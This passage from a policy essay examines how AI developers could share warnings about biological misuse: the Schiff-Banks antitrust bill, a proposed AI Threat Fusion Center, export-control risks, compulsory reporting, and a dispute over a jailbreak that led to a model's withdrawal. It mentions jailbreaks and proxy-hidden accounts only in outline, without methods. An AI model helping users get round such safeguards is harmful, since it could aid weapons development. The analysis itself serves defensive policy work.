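The usual objection is that review letters take months and that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, and even them only loosely. The delay matters for improvised cooperation, but less for a standing arrangement such as the Forum's, which would need only one letter. The objection that guidance doesn't prevent private lawsuits is stronger. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit doesn't concern threat warnings, but it shows that companies have to consider private antitrust suits as well as government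 enforcement.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would put an exemption into law, and two House members introduced a companion bill. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks. One is that AI could substantially help someone develop or use a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon. The others include foreign theft of models and the loss of human control over them.

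The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about such a risk without breaking antitrust law, provided they did so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. The bill defines that phrase to allow only an insubstantial part of the activity to have another purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and keep internal controls that limited other uses. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information would stay illegal.

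The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce one of the risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

Everything in the worked case would probably qualify for protection, but only from antitrust claims, because the account details, the jailbreak, the conversation and the biologists' finding all relate to AI's potential to help someone make a biological weapon. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), describes the bill as tracking the 2015 Act, but the bill leaves out much of the Act.

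| Protection | 2015 Act | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Information and assistance about six AI risks, including biological weapons |
| Permission to share despite other laws | Yes | No |
| Protection from lawsuits in general | Yes, courts must promptly dismiss them | No |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Yes, if the company proves good faith and exclusive purpose |
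| Joint delays of AI models | Not covered | Covered, with advance notice to the Justice Department |
| Protected channel for threat reports to government | Yes, through Homeland Security | No |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes, for shared indicators | Only for notices of a planned delay |
| Limits on regulators' use of reports | Yes | None for threat reports |
| Removal of unrelated personal information | Required | Not required |

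The bill would therefore protect the developer in the example from antitrust claims, which it has the least reason to fear. A rival's customers are unlikely to bring an antitrust case over a warning about one dangerous user. The user might well sue over privacy or defamation, and the bill would not protect the developer from those claims. It also would not override the 1986 law on communications, so sharing a conversation could still be illegal. The developer could send a report to CAISI or the FBI, but the bill would not shield that report from regulators or public-records requests.

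Even the antitrust protection is weaker in one respect. The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so the company has to show that it more likely than not met the conditions. A company with a good defence might still spend months in litigation before a court accepted it. The case for a statute rather than guidance rests largely on protecting companies from private suits, so this somewhat weakens it.

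The sponsors accepted that drawback to answer the objection that competitors would use safety as cover for collusion. One panellist told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Besides the burden of proof, the bill would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. A Just Security article calls abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards, though its authors' institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

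The danger of collusion seems small for biological warnings, because competitors learn little of commercial value from a banned user's email address or a jailbreak. A finding about what a model can do is more sensitive, especially before the model's release, because it could reveal how advanced a rival's next product is and when it might appear. The rule on internal controls is aimed at this problem, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether a company's product team had seen the finding.

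Joint delays are a much more serious worry, and they have dominated the public argument. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded, in what he called a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' request as a ruse, and by October the administration was calling it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

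None of these criticisms is aimed at a developer that warns a competitor about a would-be bioterrorist. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, argues in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's announcement that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent." This argument for sharing such warnings holds even if antitrust was never the real obstacle.

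The bill has made little visible progress. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no later action. Schiff and Banks had also tried to amend the annual defence bill. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, is nearly identical on information sharing but slightly narrower on delays. It would have let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay but did not expressly let them enter into agreements. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption.

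Congress could pass only the part of the bill on information sharing. That would remove the provision that has drawn most of the criticism, which the worked case doesn't need. But a developer with a biological warning would still need protection from lawsuits by the person named in the warning and a safe way to tell the government, both of which the 2015 Act gives companies with cyber warnings.

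## Does a system built for cyberattacks suit biological threats?

For biological threats, the cyber model works fairly well when an AI company warns a competitor about a dangerous user or a jailbreak, because the competitor can act on the warning. It works badly for sharing findings about what a model can do or secret intelligence about who wants a weapon. Several newer proposals try to handle these kinds of information.

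### The case for copying it

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models that it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disclosed five biological cases and banned the accounts, according to Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*. One user was a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Another wanted help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the work concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity.

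A banned user can move to a competitor, where the same method of bypassing safeguards may also work. Anthropic urged governments and competitors to look for similar abuse, but its public report was a slow way to warn them, since some of the misuse it described was nine months old.

The government also has information that developers lack. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, point out that companies hold data on suspicious users but lack the classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups that would help interpret it, while governments have the intelligence but lack the user data. A developer might mistake a front company for an ordinary biotechnology firm, but an intelligence analyst would recognise it. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who asks about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

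So the reasons banks share warnings also apply here, and the possible harm is far greater. Whether the same system would work is a harder question.

### How far the analogy holds

Cyberattacks happen constantly, but Hersman (2026) acknowledges in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that biological cases are rare. Anthropic's five cases were the most notable it had found rather than a full count, but even 500 would be too few to need an automated feed.

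False alarms are a serious problem when so few users mean harm. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for advanced virology and ten of them mean harm. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would concern a dangerous person. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. A false alarm in cybersecurity usually blocks an email, but here it might lead several companies to lock a legitimate scientist out of their models at once.

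Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, suggests dealing with uncertain signals by agreeing in advance what will trigger action. In 2023 H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and Panjabi had to decide whether to alert the President. The agreed trigger was sustained spread between people. Local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi waited. For AI, Panjabi's proposed triggers include evidence that someone without advanced training used a model to solve laboratory problems that once needed an expert. A model answering a dangerous question isn't enough. A sharing centre would need similar rules to decide which warnings to send.

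A biological warning is also hard to reduce to a harmless technical detail. The fingerprint of a malicious file identifies the file without showing anyone how to write one. A banned user's account details are also safe to share, apart from privacy concerns, but they may not be much use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that connected through US proxies to hide their location. To recognise such a user under another name, a rival AI company might need to see what they asked, and the questions and answers could help someone make a weapon.

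Specialists call this an information hazard: true information causes harm by reaching someone who can misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* tries to manage the hazard by sorting the results of biological tests into three groups:

- The public can see the research question, the general methods and the main findings.
- Trusted networks, including agencies and other developers, can see detailed methods, detailed results and full descriptions of how an attack might work.
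- Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets go only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

The sharing tier can change with the results, so a finding that would normally be public may stay private if it confirms a new threat. A specific weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

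Jailbreaks, the closest thing to a cyber indicator, therefore fall into the most restricted group. A rival whose model has the same weakness needs to know, so the guidelines allow a direct warning. But the guidelines don't fit a system in which one member posts a warning and everyone else downloads it.

The recipient's options depend on the warning. A developer can fix a jailbreak much as a software company patches a flaw, by training its model to refuse or adding a filter. It can also close a user's account. But no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a user whom every member has banned can still use one. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the head of Anthropic saying in February 2025 that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing dangerous biological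 information.

A finding about a model's abilities is even harder to act on. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) imagine that academics discover that a new AI design tool can produce workable designs for viruses, including ones unlike any known pathogen. A government laboratory confirms the finding. Officials then ask the developer to limit access, DNA sellers develop screening that doesn't rely on resemblance to known pathogens, and health agencies explore using the tool to design vaccines. The response is sensible, but it involves half a dozen organisations and could take years.

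Biological threats give defenders some extra time. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that AI can carry out a cyberattack directly, whereas a person with a pathogen design still has to obtain materials and make the design work in a laboratory. A warning that arrives a week late may be useless against an email attack but still valuable against someone waiting for a DNA order.

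The small number of frontier AI developers also helps. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies, and estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. That is at least $8,000 per report, which would be far too much for a malicious web address but is reasonable for a possible bioweapon. However, a small group makes it harder to report anonymously. In a group of six, the members could often guess who sent a warning, whereas a bank that reports an attack can hide among thousands of others.

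The biggest difference is that a leak of biological information could do more harm. If attackers see a leaked cyber indicator, they learn that someone has noticed them and change their address. A leaked method for making a virus more transmissible could remain useful for decades. Each new member increases the risk of a leak, but a company left out is an obvious place for a banned user to go.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

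Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and is now at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the ISAC model leaves a gap because judging a biological threat may require classified intelligence, which ISACs don't handle. Existing bodies also lack the secure computers, cleared staff and legal authority to combine that intelligence with what developers see.

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, governed jointly by government and AI companies. Developers would send it suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about their models. Intelligence agencies would contribute what they know, and government and company staff with security clearances would interpret the combined information. The center would also test models using classified information. It would start with biology, because there is relatively wide agreement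 that the risk is coming, and would work alongside the ISACs rather than replace them.

A firewall would stop officials from using the information for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies acting in good faith would get liability protection. Hersman would also keep the center separate from domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection.

The gap is real, but Hersman probably overstates how new the solution has to be. The Treasury already rewrites classified warnings so that banks can read them, and Hersman would use the same technique. The stronger argument for a new center is that information has to travel both ways, because a developer can't usefully answer an agency's questions about its users unless it is allowed to know why the agency is asking.

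Security clearances are the main practical difficulty. Hersman concedes that they are slow to obtain, that few people will get them and that only US citizens can. Many staff at AI companies may not be citizens, so circulating classified reports widely inside those companies is unrealistic. Hersman proposes a small cleared core, one-time briefings for others and versions of reports at lower classification levels. But the engineer who has to change a model's safeguards might then learn only that certain questions matter, without enough detail to write a good filter.

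Civil liberties are an equally serious concern, because the center would give intelligence agencies material from private chatbot conversations, including those of Americans. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and copy the legal oversight of the National Counterterrorism Center, which handles information about US persons. Those limits would help, but the text of a prompt can also identify people. A draft grant application, for example, normally names the applicant and the laboratory.

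Removing identifying details from a warning removes much of its value. A rival company can't look for a banned user without some way to recognise them, and the FBI can't question someone it can't identify. The firewall creates a similar problem if it keeps evidence of a planned attack from the police. The 2015 Act strikes a better balance, since it restricts regulators but lets agencies respond to a specific threat of death. A fusion center could likewise protect a company that reports a user while still letting agencies investigate that user.

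### Export controls

Hersman also notes that sharing a biological finding could itself be an offence, a risk banks seldom face when they share a malicious address. Export control and nonproliferation laws restrict information that could help someone make sensitive weapons, and a company that transmits a controlled finding risks civil penalties and criminal liability. US rules also generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a developer could break the law by sending a finding to a rival's safety team in California if the team includes a foreign national.

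The risk depends on what the warning contains. A statement that a model gave substantial help with a dangerous task seems much safer than a transcript with working instructions. But another developer would need the transcript to test its own model, and a cautious lawyer may prefer to send neither.

A formal center could reduce the uncertainty by settling who may receive such information and how. It couldn't waive the law, and Hersman accepts that Congress may have to act. The Schiff-Banks bill wouldn't solve this because it deals only with antitrust.

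### Who would send what to whom?

Other think tanks agree that the government and developers need better channels, but they disagree about where information should go.

*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a single federal contact point in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, prefers to build on what exists, with the Frontier Model Forum as one possible point of contact. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes bringing AI companies into the AI-ISAC. O'Brien and colleagues would create a government coordinator to receive evidence of dangerous capabilities.

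| Design | Senders | Information | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Developers and intelligence agencies | Suspicious behaviour, findings about models, classified intelligence | Each other, through cleared staff |
| Single federal contact point | Intelligence agencies, and CAISI with reports from industry | Intelligence, company risk reports and test results | The intelligence director's office, which alerts agencies and industry |
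| Existing bodies with a wider role | National security agencies | Threat intelligence and security expertise | Developers, perhaps through the Forum |
| | Developers and testers | Sensitive findings and incidents | CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control bureau |
| AI-ISAC with developers as members | Developers, infrastructure operators and government | AI-security threats | Each other |
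| Coordinated disclosure | Developers, outside testers and researchers | Evidence of dangerous capabilities | A government coordinator, which alerts the agencies that can respond |

O'Brien and colleagues' coordinated disclosure plan is the most fully developed proposal for reporting a finding about a model. It tentatively names the health department as the lead on biological weapons and would exempt companies' trade secrets from public-records requests. They compared it with the Senate group's AI-focused ISAC and objected that a body covering all "AI risks" could be overwhelmed by reports. They also wanted the work done inside government for security reasons. But their plan tracks dangerous capabilities rather than users, so it would do little to warn one company about a user another had banned.

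The strength of the enlarged AI-ISAC, by contrast, is that it would connect developers with one another. Egan and colleagues note that the legal form is flexible enough to admit members from outside critical infrastructure, but they don't explain how the organization would handle a biological finding too sensitive to share with most of its members.

The single contact point would solve a simpler problem, which is that developers may not know which agency to call. The White House has taken a step towards this by putting the director of national intelligence in charge of its AI task force. However, Rosen and Covino name only one defending agency as a recipient, CISA, which has no particular expertise in disease.

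CSET warns that too much secrecy could breed mistrust abroad. It accepts that some capabilities and incidents need confidential handling, but notes that public disclosure lets outside experts respond. All the closed designs would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether warnings were accurate or whether anyone acted on them.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that continuous sharing and one-way incident reports need separate systems, as they have under the cyber laws of 2015 and 2022. The Forum warns that companies would share less if joining a sharing group could trigger a duty to report.

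The Forum isn't neutral, because its members would have to obey any reporting law. Still, its distinction between required reporting and voluntary sharing makes sense for biology. A developer might have to report that its model gave a user real help towards a weapon, but be free to discuss a puzzling set of questions with a competitor. If both went to a regulator, the developer would have a reason to keep the puzzling cases to itself. The Forum also lets members use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as to test models and improve safeguards.

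The main argument for mandatory sharing is that a voluntary system collects the least information from the companies that take the least care. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to weaken as the disadvantages of openness grow. They want officials to prepare a mandatory scheme now and use it if voluntary sharing fails. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in a 2023 order to require reports on powerful models. Critics said this stretched a law meant for national defence, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

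Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord calls for stronger internal controls on risks including biosecurity, but its weakness, as Panjabi points out, is that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Some compulsory reporting already exists. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. But the act's definition of these incidents mostly covers harm that has happened, so a developer that stopped a would-be weapon maker and banned the account would probably not have to report it. National standards were still in progress when the White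 House task force met in November.

### What the government has done to trust

Any of these systems would need companies to believe that reporting a problem to the government won't leave them worse off. Two episodes in 2026 gave them reason to doubt that.

On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Officials feared that users could get round those safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, and the company shut Fable down worldwide. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying it was triggered by a narrow jailbreak. It restored both models on 30 June after an agreement with the government, but the department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions.

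The dispute was about hacking, but jailbreaks are also among the most useful things a developer could share about biological misuse. A company lawyer might conclude that news of a jailbreak can take a product off the market for 18 days. Hersman concludes instead that the two sides improvised because they lacked shared facts and a routine for discussing them. Both conclusions are reasonable, and together they explain why Hersman pairs closer contact with a firewall.

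The Federal Trade Commission's investigation raised a similar worry. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency may have good reasons to investigate, but it might request a written warning about biological misuse. The 2015 Act's limits on regulators generally wouldn't cover such a warning, and a promise from a new center probably wouldn't bind the agency unless Congress put it into law.

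### What biosecurity specialists would do first

CSIS, a Washington think tank, made three main recommendations in its August 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism, and a sharing centre was not among them. It recommended that Congress and the administration fund CAISI and its parent agency, that CAISI test AI tools that design biological sequences, and that the government develop better screening of DNA orders. It argued that screening against lists is becoming inadequate, because the main federal list has only 63 regulated pathogens and toxins and an AI tool might design something that matches none of them. SecureBio similarly prioritises independent tests and rules that keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users.

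Unlike a warning system, these measures can work against someone whom no developer has noticed. Sharing is still useful, because a test that finds a dangerous ability helps only if the right people hear about it. But the measures suggest that the AI-ISAC's membership should differ from a cyber centre's. Panjabi regards DNA suppliers and automated laboratories as the places where digital knowledge becomes a physical capability. A supplier that knew about a banned user could check its orders for that person, even after they had switched to a downloaded model that no AI company could monitor.
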